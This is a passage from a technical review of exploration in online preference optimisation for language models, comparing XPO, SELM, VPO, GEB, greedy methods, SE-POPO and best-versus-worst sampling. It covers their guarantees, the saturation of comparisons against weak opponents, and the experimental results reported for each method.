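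Drawing both responses from the current policy breaks this connection. Xie and colleagues warn that it can stop XPO from exploring when β is small, even if the reference model has good coverage. But the second response does not have to come from the reference model. Their proof covers any fixed policy, and the 2025 conference version of their paper describes a variant that samples the second response from a policy chosen at random from those trained so far. The optimism term then uses responses from that same mixture of policies.

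### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem assumes that the set of candidate policies, Π, contains the optimum. It also assumes that no candidate's log-probability for any response differs from the reference model's by more than V/β, for some constant V. With a suitable α, the best policy after T comparisons then falls short of the optimum by at most about

(V + R) · e²ᴿ · √(C · log|Π| / T)

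where R bounds the reward and |Π| is the number of candidates. This leaves out a constant and some logarithmic factors. Reaching a shortfall of ε therefore takes on the order of C · log|Π|/ε² comparisons, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range.

The quantity C is the *coverability* of the candidate policies. It measures how well a single distribution over responses, chosen with full knowledge of the candidates, could cover all of them at once. For a single prompt, it equals

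C = Σ (the highest probability that any candidate gives to response y)

with the sum over all responses y. If every candidate is the same policy, C is 1. If there are 1,000 candidates and no two ever write the same response, C is 1,000.

Coverability doesn't depend on the quality of the reference model. In the two-response problem it is about 2 at every β, since each response has a candidate that almost always produces it. A guarantee based on the reference model's coverage would instead depend on the optimal policy's probability of the better response divided by the reference model's, a ratio of about 268,000 at β = 0.01. XPO avoids this exponential dependence on 1/β because its guarantee uses coverability.

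Coverability is hard to estimate for a real language model. The general upper bound is the number of possible responses, which is 10⁵⁰⁰ for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The true value could be much smaller, because language models trained from the same starting point share much of their behaviour. If it isn't much smaller, the optimistic policy could use its comparisons on one bad but novel response after another.

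The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The optimism term makes this loss non-convex even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β approaches zero. This may make XPO's statistical advantage over passive sampling harder to achieve at small β, where its guarantee improves most.

### The experiment used a different pair

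In the first version of the XPO paper, from May 2024, Xie and colleagues ran a proof-of-concept experiment comparing XPO with their online DPO baseline on the same Llama 3 model. Each of the three rounds used a large batch of prompts, and a preference model acted as the judge. The table also includes Dong and colleagues' final model, which pairs the best of eight responses with the worst and so requires four times as many generated responses. Arena-Hard is a chat benchmark like AlpacaEval 2, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

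| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Online DPO, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | 23.3 / 23.7 / 27.3 | 19.2 / 20.1 / 24.9 | 77.8 / 72.1 / 72.9 |
| XPO, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | 22.1 / 24.7 / 29.4 | 18.7 / 23.2 / 27.2 | 76.6 / 75.5 / 76.0 |
| Best versus worst of eight | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

After three rounds, XPO led online DPO by about two points on each chat benchmark and three on GSM8K. However, Xie and colleagues caution that win rates on the chat benchmarks can vary by three or four points between training runs that differ only in their random seed, which is more than XPO's lead on those benchmarks.

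The experiment also departed from the algorithm in the theorem. Both responses came from the current policy, a choice the paper warns against. This made no difference in the first round, because the current policy was still the reference model. From the second round on, the judge compared two responses from the trained policy, and the optimism term used responses from the preference data. The weight α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. Any benefit in the last round must therefore have come from the policy from the earlier rounds and the responses it wrote.

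The experiment therefore tested a small bonus added to passive sampling and provides almost no evidence about pairing with a reference model. The conference version by Xie and colleagues describes its focus as purely theoretical and has no experiment section.

### Similar bonuses with other pairs

Two groups proposed closely related bonuses in the same week as XPO. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the reward instead of the policy. It fits the reward with a bonus for the largest improvement over the reference model that the reward allows, after a KL penalty. Writing the reward in terms of the policy that achieves this improvement turns the bonus into −αβ times the average log-probability that policy assigns to the reference model's responses. This is XPO's term, up to a rescaling of α.

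The resulting method, SELM, forms its pairs differently, starting from a dataset in which each prompt already has a chosen and a rejected response. It splits the prompts into three portions, one per round. For each prompt, the latest model generates one new response, a small reward model ranks all three, and SELM keeps the best and the worst as the training pair. At least one response in each pair therefore comes from the original dataset. If the new response ranks in the middle, both do, although the optimism term still lowers the new response's probability.

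SELM also replaces its reference model with the newly trained policy after every round, so the baseline in the optimism term is the previous round's policy. Each round therefore pushes the model away from the responses it was recently generating. Zhang and colleagues use Xie and colleagues' technique to prove a guarantee, but it covers a theoretical version of SELM that is closer to XPO.

They compared SELM with iterative DPO on the same prompts, using the same ranking step for both, so the bonus was the only intended difference. They tuned the settings for DPO and then reused them for SELM. The numbers are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

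| Starting model | Before | Iterative DPO, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | SELM, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, after one round of DPO | 15.4 | 20.5 / 22.1 / 22.2 | 20.5 / 21.8 / 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 30.9 / 33.9 / 33.2 | 31.1 / 33.5 / 34.7 |

The bonus made almost no difference in the first two rounds but added 2.1 and 1.5 points in the third. This is at least consistent with better exploration, which should help only after the model has trained on the responses that exploration produced. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of different α values, a very small α made the method behave like DPO, and a large one made the model too optimistic to be effective.

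The second method, value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) by Cen and colleagues, draws both responses from the current policy. When VPO fits the reward to the data, it adds an optimistic bonus for rewards under which the best achievable value of J is high. To fix the undetermined constant, it requires the average reward of a fixed *calibration policy* to be zero. Written in terms of the policy, the bonus then lowers the log-probability of the calibration policy's responses. If the calibration policy is the reference model, this term is the same as XPO's, and the two methods differ in how they sample the pair of responses. Xie and colleagues point out that VPO's guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in known features and depends exponentially on the KL parameter.

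Count-based online preference optimisation (COPO), which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2025, ties its bonus more directly to the data by giving a larger bonus to responses that resemble few of those collected so far. Exact counts are useless for text because almost every response is new, so COPO attaches random coin flips to past responses and trains a small network to predict them. The average of n coin flips, scored +1 and −1, has an expected square of 1/n, so a prediction near zero indicates that the past data contain many similar responses. XPO's bonus uses no such count, and XPO relies on the DPO loss to end optimism about responses that have already lost comparisons.

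### Can a bonus pull sampling back towards the reference model?

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* argues that existing exploratory bonuses fail to produce optimism and may even favour responses that the reference model already generates often. This is correct for the bonus the paper analyses, but that bonus lacks the baseline that makes XPO and SELM work.

The bonus is the highest value of J that the fitted reward allows, with nothing subtracted. Under the usual KL penalty, this equals β log Z(x), the part of the reward that comparisons leave undetermined. Training can raise it by adding a constant to every reward, so the bonus has no effect on the policy. The paper's Lemma 3.1 shows that the bonus is useless in the standard setting, but not that it shifts the policy in any direction.

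A real pull appears when the penalty is a different divergence. One example is the forward KL divergence, which swaps the positions of the policy and the reference model in the formula. If the reward's constant is fixed in the way the paper does, the bonus becomes β times

E₀[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

This term is highest when the policy equals the reference model, so maximising it undoes exploration. It is XPO's term with the sign reversed. The paper proves similar results for a broad family of divergences.

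Subtracting the reference model's average reward removes the pull under any of these divergences. The bonus is then the largest improvement over the reference model that any policy can achieve. It can't be negative, because the reference model is one of the available policies and its improvement over itself is zero. The bonus is zero when the reference model is optimal under the fitted reward, so raising it moves the policy away from the reference model. Zhang and colleagues include this subtraction in their stated objective, so Lemma 3.1 doesn't describe that objective. The paper attributes the success of earlier methods to "approximations and adaptations", and it accepts that XPO, SELM and VPO, in their original implementations, satisfy its definition of optimism.

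That definition requires the bonus to encourage responses more strongly when past policies rarely generated them. Because the mixture of past policies is hard to compute, the paper uses the reference model in its place. This is a rough substitute for uncertainty, because a response that the reference model rarely generates may have appeared in hundreds of comparisons since training began.

The proposed remedy, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), corrects the reward using the reference model's probabilities to offset the penalty's pull toward that model. Under the KL penalty, it yields bonuses such as the average of −π(y | x) or of 1/π(y | x) over the reference model's responses. XPO's −log π(y | x) belongs to the same family. In practice, GEB applies the bonus only to rejected responses to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones.

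The experiments ran every method in the same three-round loop, in order to isolate the bonus. These are win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, under the KL penalty:

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, no bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, range of three versions | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

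None of the three older bonuses beat plain DPO by much on both models, and XPO and SELM each did worse than DPO on one model. GEB was more consistent, with gains between 1.2 and 2.6 points. But on AlpacaEval 2, GEB's three versions scored between 24.9 and 28.3, against 25.7 for DPO, and their responses were hardly more varied than DPO's, as measured by a count of distinct word sequences.

Another experiment tested the case where exploration should matter most. Starting from 17,000 mathematics problems, the researchers removed about 5,000 that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest, using an automatic checker to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The trained models then made 16 attempts at each test problem. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt was 56.9% for DPO and between 61.9% and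 62.8% for GEB. On AIME 2025, a difficult school competition, the share was 23.2% for DPO and between 28.2% and 29.5% for GEB. These gains are larger than any in the chat experiments, which suggests that passive sampling was already adequate for most of the chat prompts.

### Does the learner need optimism at all?

Wu and colleagues keep XPO's way of pairing responses but remove its optimism. Each round's policy is optimal for the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward, as in XPO when α is zero. They call the method greedy because it uses this estimate without adjusting it, although the policy still samples its responses at random.

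Greedy learning usually fails in problems of this kind because the learner can commit to an apparently good option and never try the others. The KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference model. No fitted reward can therefore reduce the probability of a response to zero if the reference model can produce it, and samples from the reference model provide some information about every response the optimal policy might produce.

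The penalty also limits the loss from small errors. Wu and colleagues use a bound in which a policy's shortfall is at most 1/β times its average squared reward error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. As comparisons accumulate, the squared error after t rounds falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, so the total loss over T rounds grows with log T instead of √T.

Both parts of the argument depend on β. At β = 1, the optimal policy's probability for a response is between 0.37 and 2.7 times the reference model's, so the reference model explores nearly as well as any policy could. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's probability can be up to about 22,000 times the reference model's. This upper limit, e^(1/β), is also a factor in Wu and colleagues' bound on the total loss.

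They leave open whether this factor is necessary, but the stalling example suggests that something close to it is. While the greedy policy still equals the reference model, pairing the two is the same as passive sampling, and the first 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 can pass without a useful comparison. In a harsher version, the two rewards are 1 and 0, and the reference model writes the better response with probability exp(−0.9/β). The greedy learner can then stall for about ½ · exp(0.9/β) rounds and lose about 0.1 in each. This delay arises because training resolves ties in favour of the reference model, so a better proof couldn't remove it. Resolving ties in favour of the untried response would be a form of optimism.

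The logarithmic bound is therefore compatible with the failure of passive sampling. The bound describes how the loss grows with the number of rounds when β is fixed, and its constant, which is exponential in 1/β, is large enough to allow the stall. XPO's bound grows faster, roughly as √T in total over T rounds, but has no exponential factor in 1/β. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when β is large relative to the rewards or the number of rounds is very large, and XPO has the better one when β is small and coverability is moderate.

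Wu and colleagues simulated only the first case, with six possible responses, a reward with 25 parameters and β = 1, which makes the exponential factor just 2.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, greedy sampling performed about as well as two optimistic versions, though its total loss became slightly higher over the rounds. This is good evidence that optimism adds little when the penalty is strong.

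*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) strengthens the case for greedy learning by using a less demanding measure of success. Kang draws both responses from the current policy and judges the fitted reward only by whether the response it ranks highest is truly the best, ignoring the probabilities of all other responses. If the best response beats every other by a fixed margin under every reward that training could choose, the total loss by this measure stays below a constant, however long training runs. The same holds for online DPO when training finds the exact minimum.

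This constant is again exponential in 1/β, and for pairs the bound grows at least as fast as exp(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute value of the reward after subtracting the reference model's average. At B = 1 and β = ⅓, that factor is about 26 billion, yet in Kang's simulation at that β the loss per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. The bound is clearly very loose for this problem. But the simulation's reference model chose uniformly among six responses, so it produced the best one a sixth of the time, and the learner did not have to find a response that the reference model almost never produces.

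## When is the second response too weak to be informative?

XPO uses the reference model as a baseline, which stays fixed while the policy improves. After a few successful rounds, the policy may write much better responses than the reference model. Chen and colleagues argue that comparisons between the two then become much less informative, because the policy's response nearly always wins, whether it is good or excellent.

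Suppose the policy can write a response with reward 5 or one with reward 6. Against a second response with reward 0, they win with probability 0.993 and 0.998, respectively. Against a second response with reward 5, they win with probability 0.50 and 0.73.

Against the weaker opponent, worth 0, only rare losses distinguish the two responses. In 1,000 comparisons, the response worth 5 loses about seven times and the response worth 6 two or three times. If the developers split the labels evenly between the two responses, telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 4,400 labels against the opponent at 0 and about 73 against the opponent at 5. Careless raters make this harder, because a rater who accidentally picks the wrong response once in 100 comparisons adds about ten losses per 1,000, more than either response would have without those errors.

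### From a flat curve to an exponential bound

The slope of the logistic curve is ¼ at a reward gap of zero and close to e⁻ᶻ at a large gap z. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The usual analysis of optimistic methods then runs as follows:

1. After n comparisons, the learner knows a win probability to within roughly 1/√n.
2. At a gap near R, changing a reward by a small amount changes the win probability by only about e⁻ᴿ times that amount.
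3. An error of 1/√n in the win probability can therefore hide a reward error of about eᴿ/√n.
4. Reducing the reward error to ε takes on the order of e²ᴿ/ε² comparisons.

Step 1 is pessimistic when one side nearly always wins, because an almost certain outcome also varies less from one label to the next. Allowing for this reduces the requirement to about eᴿ/ε², which is still exponential. On this sharper calculation, the number of labels needed to measure a reward gap to a given precision grows as follows:

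| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Labels needed, relative to a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 5,500 |

Chen and colleagues argue that the exponential is a real limitation of existing algorithms, not a product of weak analysis, but they support this with the intuition above rather than a proven lower bound. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove a lower bound for an optimistic policy paired with a fixed reference model.

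Their example has three possible responses, worth 0, r − 2 and r. The reference model writes each of the two good responses with probability 1/κ and the bad one the rest of the time. Li and Yan prove that the policy can stay at least 0.01 below the optimal value of J for as many rounds as the smaller of κ and eʳ/2. This happens with probability at least 1/64, whatever the initial policy and however large the optimism bonus. (The proof assumes that β is at most 1 and κ at most exp(r/β).)

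At r = 10, the good responses beat the bad one 99.97% and 99.995% of the time. The stall can last about 11,000 rounds if the reference model writes each good response at most once in 11,000 attempts. If it wrote each one once in 100 attempts, the theorem would guarantee a stall of only 100 rounds, since the judge would soon compare the policy's response with a good one. The shortfall and the probability in the theorem are both small, but neither shrinks as the reward range grows.

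### Replacing the opponent in stages

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps the gap small by upgrading the opponent. It has an inner routine called POPO (preference-incentive online preference optimisation) and an outer loop that decides whom POPO plays against:

1. Make the reference model the first opponent.
2. Run POPO for T rounds. In each round, sample one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, ask the judge for a label, and retrain the policy on the DPO loss plus an optimism bonus.
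3. Take an even mixture of the policies that POPO trained during those T rounds, and make it the next opponent.
4. Repeat until there have been R intervals, rounding up. The mixture from the last interval is the final policy.

POPO's own policy starts from the reference model again in every interval, while the opponent gets stronger.

XPO's bonus grows with the predicted improvement in reward, while POPO's grows with the predicted probability of beating the opponent. If the opponent has a reward of 0, raising a response's predicted reward from 5 to 6 adds 1 to a bonus based on reward but only 0.004 to one based on win probability. POPO's bonus therefore encourages little optimism about differences that comparisons with this opponent could hardly confirm or refute.

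The policy learns quickly when its performance is measured in win probability. Theorem 4.4 shows that, over T rounds against a fixed opponent, the policy's average win probability is about √(d/T) below the best policy's, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for the KL penalty. Here d is the number of features that determine win probabilities. The bound doesn't include the reward range R because the theorem never converts win probabilities back into rewards.

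The loss in reward from a given error in win probability depends on the opponent. Suppose the best response has a reward of 6, and each interval produces a policy whose win probability is 0.01 below the best response's. For simplicity, assume the policy always writes the same response.

| Opponent's reward | Best response wins | Policy's response wins | Policy's reward | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
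| 0 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 4.37 | 1.63 |
| 4.37 | 0.836 | 0.826 | 5.93 | 0.07 |

With the same error of 0.01, a shortfall of 1.63 goes undetected in the first interval and one of 0.07 in the second. Even the first interval is useful, because a policy that wins 98.8% of its comparisons must be much better than its opponent.

### The preference-to-reward lemma

Lemma 4.1 makes the conversion precise. Let y⋆ be the best response to a prompt, y the policy's response and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

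r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)]

The factor in front is linear in R, where the earlier argument had an exponential. The proof divides the possibilities into three cases, using the fact that y can beat y′ at most 73% of the time when its lead is at most 1:

- If y⋆ beats y′ more than 80% of the time, the two win probabilities differ by at least 0.05. The reward shortfall can't exceed R, and 20R × 0.05 = R, so the inequality holds.
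- If y beats y′ less than 45% of the time, the difference is again at least 0.05, because y⋆ is at least as good as y′ and wins at least half its comparisons.
- Otherwise, both reward gaps lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The logistic curve is steep there, with a slope of at least 0.149, so a difference in reward shows up clearly as a difference in win probability.

The condition on y is one-sided, so the lemma still holds when a response is far worse than the opponent's, even though the logistic curve is just as flat in that direction. Responses worth 0 and 1 both almost always lose to an opponent worth 6, so the labels barely distinguish them. But the best response would win at least half the time against that opponent, so we can still tell from the labels that both are far from the best. If both responses beat a weak opponent almost every time, however, the labels don't indicate how much better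 a response could be.

The outer loop improves the opponent until the lemma applies. While the best response leads the opponent by more than 1, any policy with a nearly optimal win probability must be clearly better than the opponent. The proof relies on the gap shrinking by one unit per interval, so R intervals are enough. In the example above, the gap shrank by more than four units in the first interval.

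The February 2025 version of the paper by Chen and colleagues gives the resulting number of comparisons as on the order of

d · R⁷ · log N / ε²

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, leaving out other logarithmic factors. The seventh power comes from simple bookkeeping. The lemma contributes one factor of R to the final error, the accumulation of errors over R intervals contributes another, and a third covers prompts on which the last opponent is still too weak, where the loss can be as large as R. The error is therefore about R³√(d/T), so each interval needs R⁶ rounds, and there are R intervals.

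XPO's guarantee implies a factor of e⁴ᴿ in the number of comparisons, while SE-POPO's implies R⁷. At R = 5, these are about 485 million and 78,125. Part of this gap arises because the two upper bounds are not equally tight. The sharper exponential rate of eᴿ is only 148 at R = 5, and it stays below R⁷ until R passes about 21. SE-POPO's bound shows that exponential growth is avoidable, but not that the algorithm needs fewer labels at the reward ranges developers are likely to meet.

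The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in fixed features of the two responses, though an appendix extends the result to more general preference models. The KL coefficient β must shrink faster than 1/√T, so with 10,000 rounds per interval it must be well below 0.01.

### The experiments kept the opponent level with the policy

As written, POPO's bonus requires fresh responses from the policy at every training step, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They replaced it with

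σ(−β log[π(y′ | x)/π₀(y′ | x)])

averaged over the opponent's responses y′. This rewards the policy for making those responses less likely, as XPO's bonus does for the reference model's responses. They prove that the two versions of the POPO bonus differ by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the theory for one carries over to the other when β is small.

The runs used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. They didn't hold an opponent fixed for an interval. Both responses came from the current policy in all three methods, and the reference model in the loss was replaced by the new policy after every round. DPO, XPO and SE-POPO therefore differed only in their bonus. These are the results after the third round:

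| | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, training judge: win rate | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Held-out prompts, training judge: average reward | −2.33 | −2.09 | −2.03 |
| AlpacaEval prompts, training judge: win rate | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| AlpacaEval prompts, training judge: average reward | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
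| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO scores highest on every measure of quality, and its AlpacaEval 2 score is slightly above the 39.3 of Llama 3 405B Instruct, a model about 50 times larger. But Chen and colleagues chose the bonus weights for XPO and SE-POPO by their performance on AlpacaEval, which gives both methods an advantage over DPO on that benchmark. They also consider public benchmarks a poor guide, because the judge differs from the one used in training. With the training judge, SE-POPO leads XPO by at most 0.6 points in win rate and 0.06 in reward. On nine academic benchmarks, the three methods finished within 1.3 points of one another.

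The similarity to XPO is expected with these settings. At β = 0.1, making a response 22,000 times less likely moves the argument of the sigmoid only from 0 to 1, where the curve is still nearly straight. In this range, POPO's bonus acts much like XPO's with a weight of αβ/4. The values of α give weights of 0.0025 for SE-POPO and 0.001 for XPO in the first round, half that in the second, and zero in the third. The main comparison is therefore close to a test of XPO's bonus at two strengths.

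A separate ablation did vary the pairing. It used iterative DPO without any bonus and drew the second response either from the current policy or from the initial model:

| Second response from | Win rate against the initial model, rounds 2 / 3 | Average reward, rounds 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 87.0 / 91.2 | −3.35 / −0.02 |
| Initial model | 86.8 / 89.4 | −4.09 / −2.63 |

(The paper's table prints the two round-three rewards the other way round. Its main results give −0.02 for DPO with both responses from the current policy, and its discussion also fits the order shown here.)

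Between the second and third rounds, average reward rose by 3.3 with the current policy as the opponent and by 1.5 with the initial model. The win rates hardly reflect this difference because they are also measured against a weak opponent, the initial model. A developer who tracked only win rate would have thought the two pairings almost equally good.

The ablation result is consistent with the saturation argument but doesn't isolate saturation as the cause. When the third round's comparisons were collected, the policy was beating the initial model about 87% of the time. If the reward gap were the same on every prompt, it would be about 1.9, and each label would carry a little under half as much information as a label comparing two equally good responses. If the gap varies across prompts, the average information per label is even lower. But pairing with the initial model also means that half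 of the training text comes from an outdated policy, which could slow DPO even if no comparison were saturated.

### How far the criticism reaches

Saturation requires a large reward gap and at least three levels of quality. When all rewards lie within one unit of each other, even the pair with the largest gap needs only 1.3 times as many labels as a pair with equal rewards. In the two-response problem that can stall online DPO, the gap is only ½, so saturation has almost no effect.

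One of Chen and colleagues' motivating examples is questions with a unique correct solution, where preferences are heavily skewed. The need for three levels weakens this example. If every wrong answer is equally bad, a correct answer beats a wrong one at once and the policy has nothing more to learn, so the flat curve does no harm. The flat curve matters when some responses that beat the opponent are still much better than others, as when two proofs are both correct but one is much clearer.

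The second response is most likely to become too weak when it comes from a fixed reference model, as in XPO and Option I of Xiong and colleagues' design, because the reward gap between the two responses grows as training succeeds. This is less likely in the XPO variant that samples the second response from a random earlier policy, because the pool of earlier policies improves along with the current one.

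Chen and colleagues go too far in extending the criticism to any second policy that differs from the current one. The enhancer's KL limit excludes policies whose estimated value of J trails the main agent's by more than the remaining uncertainty could explain. As the uncertainty shrinks, so does the gap the limit allows. Early in training, however, the limit is loose and the enhancer may still be poor, and Xiong and colleagues' own bound contains the minimum slope of the logistic curve. An enhancer without a KL limit, like the one in PbPO, lacks this protection.

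Drawing both responses from the current policy usually keeps the reward gap small, but the judge may then compare the wrong responses. Li and Yan show this for VPO, an optimistic method that samples this way. Their example has one response worth 1 and two worth 0, and VPO's baseline, the calibration policy, mostly produces the best one. If neither of the first two draws is the best response, the data leave uncertain how the other two compare with the baseline, so VPO's optimism favours them. VPO then keeps comparing them with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the baseline. With probability at least 0.16, the policy stays ½ or more below the optimum for up to ½·exp(r/β) rounds, where r is the largest reward the learner allows. At r = 1 and β = 0.1, this is again about 11,000 rounds, even though no comparison is near saturation.

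As a remedy, Li and Yan pair a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and reset the baseline for optimism to the current policy each round. The opponent therefore improves every round, whereas SE-POPO's improves once per interval. Li and Yan prove that the total loss over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T for small β, and depends polynomially on all the model's parameters. However, the proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the bound grows with at least the square of the list's length, so it offers no usable guarantee for free text.

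Comparing any of these bounds with SE-POPO's requires care, because Chen and colleagues measure shortfall as the plain difference in expected reward between the best policy and the learned one, with no KL penalty. Wu and colleagues, whose greedy method has a total loss that grows only logarithmically, measure the shortfall in J. A policy can be perfect on one measure and poor on the other. Suppose there are two responses with rewards 6 and 5, and the reference model writes the better one once in 268,000 attempts. At β = 0.1, the policy that maximises J writes the better response only 8% of the time, so its shortfall is zero in J but 0.92 in plain reward.

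Measuring performance by the KL-regularised objective J doesn't remove the dependence on the reward range. Li and Yan's lower bound for pairing with a reference model uses J, so saturation can slow learning on that measure too.

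## What do temperature changes and best-versus-worst sampling do instead?

Xiong and colleagues' enhancer depends on an uncertainty formula that nobody can compute for a full language model, so developers who want two different responses use methods that need less computation. Dong and colleagues take one rule from the theory and make the two policies differ as much as possible while keeping the KL divergence moderate. The second response can come from another saved version of the model or from the same model at another temperature, or the model can write several responses and a scorer can choose which to compare. These methods keep no record of what the judge has already compared, so they can't target what past comparisons leave uncertain.

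### Another checkpoint or another temperature

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early work on Claude. Crowdworkers chose between two responses at each turn of a conversation, and the responses could come from the same model or from different ones. Late in the project, Anthropic often deployed several RLHF models at once, partly to track progress by comparing them and "(perhaps)" to make the data more diverse. Exploration seems to have been a secondary aim, though later papers cite this practice as an exploration strategy.

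Comparing responses from two successive checkpoints tests whatever the latest training changed. If the last update made answers longer, many pairs will differ in length, and training on the labels can reverse the change if the judge dislikes it. Li and Yan's method also pairs the current policy with the previous round's. But these pairs can't include a kind of response that neither checkpoint writes.

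Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoint mixing in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, using models that solve math problems with a Python interpreter. For each problem, they collected 20 attempts from the current model and 10 from the previous round's, then paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one. Another run took all 30 attempts from the current model. After three rounds, the mixed version solved 83.9% of GSM8K problems and 51.2% of problems in MATH, a harder benchmark, compared with 83.1% and 49.5% for the unmixed version.

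These gaps are close to what chance could produce on test sets of 1,319 and 5,000 questions. The trend across rounds is more suggestive: the unmixed run stopped improving on MATH in the third round, while the mixed run kept improving. By the last round, 76% of attempts were correct, up from 47% in the first, so the older model probably supplied mistakes that the current one no longer made.

*Temperature* controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the model raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that at every step one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1. Lowering T from 1.0 to 0.7 cuts the less likely token's probability to 0.04, and raising T to 1.5 increases it to 0.19. A 200-token response would then contain about 8 of the less likely tokens at T = 0.7, 20 at T = 1.0 and 38 at T = 1.5.

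For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta drew the two responses from different model variants and varied the temperature to maximise diversity. Human annotators then chose between them.

Temperature changes randomness everywhere, even where the judge's preferences are already known. Raising it enough to produce a very rare response can also ruin ordinary ones. In the two-response problem on which online DPO can stall, the better response has a probability of about one in 268,000 at β = 0.01. If the model chose between the responses in a single token, raising that probability to 1% would require a temperature of about 2.7. At that temperature, the less likely token in the previous example would appear about 31% of the time, which would make most long answers incoherent.

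### How far best-of-n moves a policy

In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n responses and a scorer keeps the highest-scored one. The developer can pair that response with a plain sample from the same model. The exploring policy is then a reweighted version of the current policy, and the size of the reweighting is easy to calculate.

Let F be the share of the model's responses that score below a given response. That response is the best of n only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by about n · F^(n−1), assuming no ties and no single response that is common. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives a KL divergence from the current policy of

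log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 8, this is 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the expression as an upper bound that applies more generally. The true divergence can be far smaller when some responses are common, so *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tighter estimate.

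The same formula shows that the method can make a response at most n times as probable. In the stalling problem, best-of-8 raises the better response's probability from one in 268,000 to about one in 33,500, with a KL divergence of only 0.00004 nats. With eight samples per round instead of two, the first useful comparison comes after about 33,500 rounds on average instead of 134,000, but the model still has to write about 268,000 responses, because selection doesn't change how often it generates the better one.

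*Best-versus-worst of n* pairs the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one, which makes the gap in scores much larger. The table gives the average gaps in standard deviations, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

| n | KL from the current policy to best-of-n, in nats | Gap between best and a separate plain sample | Gap between best and worst | KL between best-of-n and worst-of-n, in nats |
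|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 2.85 | 18.2 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 3.53 | 49.8 |

Going from two samples to eight multiplies the best-to-worst gap by 2.5, but doubling again to 16 adds only a quarter. With eight samples, the gap is 2.85 standard deviations, so its size in reward depends on how much the rewards of the model's responses vary. If the standard deviation is one unit of reward, a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers the best response to the worst 95% of the time. This falls to 64% if the standard deviation is 0.2, and saturation is then not a concern.

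The last column of the table matters for the theory. Best-of-8 and worst-of-8 are each only 1.2 nats from the current policy but 18 nats from each other, because each tends to select responses that the other almost never selects.

### The RLHF Workflow recipe

Dong and colleagues combined temperature changes with best-versus-worst sampling. Each of their three rounds works as follows:

1. Run DPO for two epochs on all the comparisons so far.
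2. For each new prompt, sample half of the responses at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7.
3. Score the responses with a reward model, and pair the highest-scored with the lowest-scored.
4. Discard the pair if the two responses are identical, and otherwise add it to the data with the higher-scored response as the winner.

(The paper's description of the method sets n at 8, but its account of data generation mentions 16 responses per prompt.)

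The temperatures make the recipe less exploratory than it sounds. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the policy unchanged and 0.7 makes it more conservative, so half of the candidates are less varied than ordinary samples. These candidates probably help by more reliably providing good responses for the top of the ranking.

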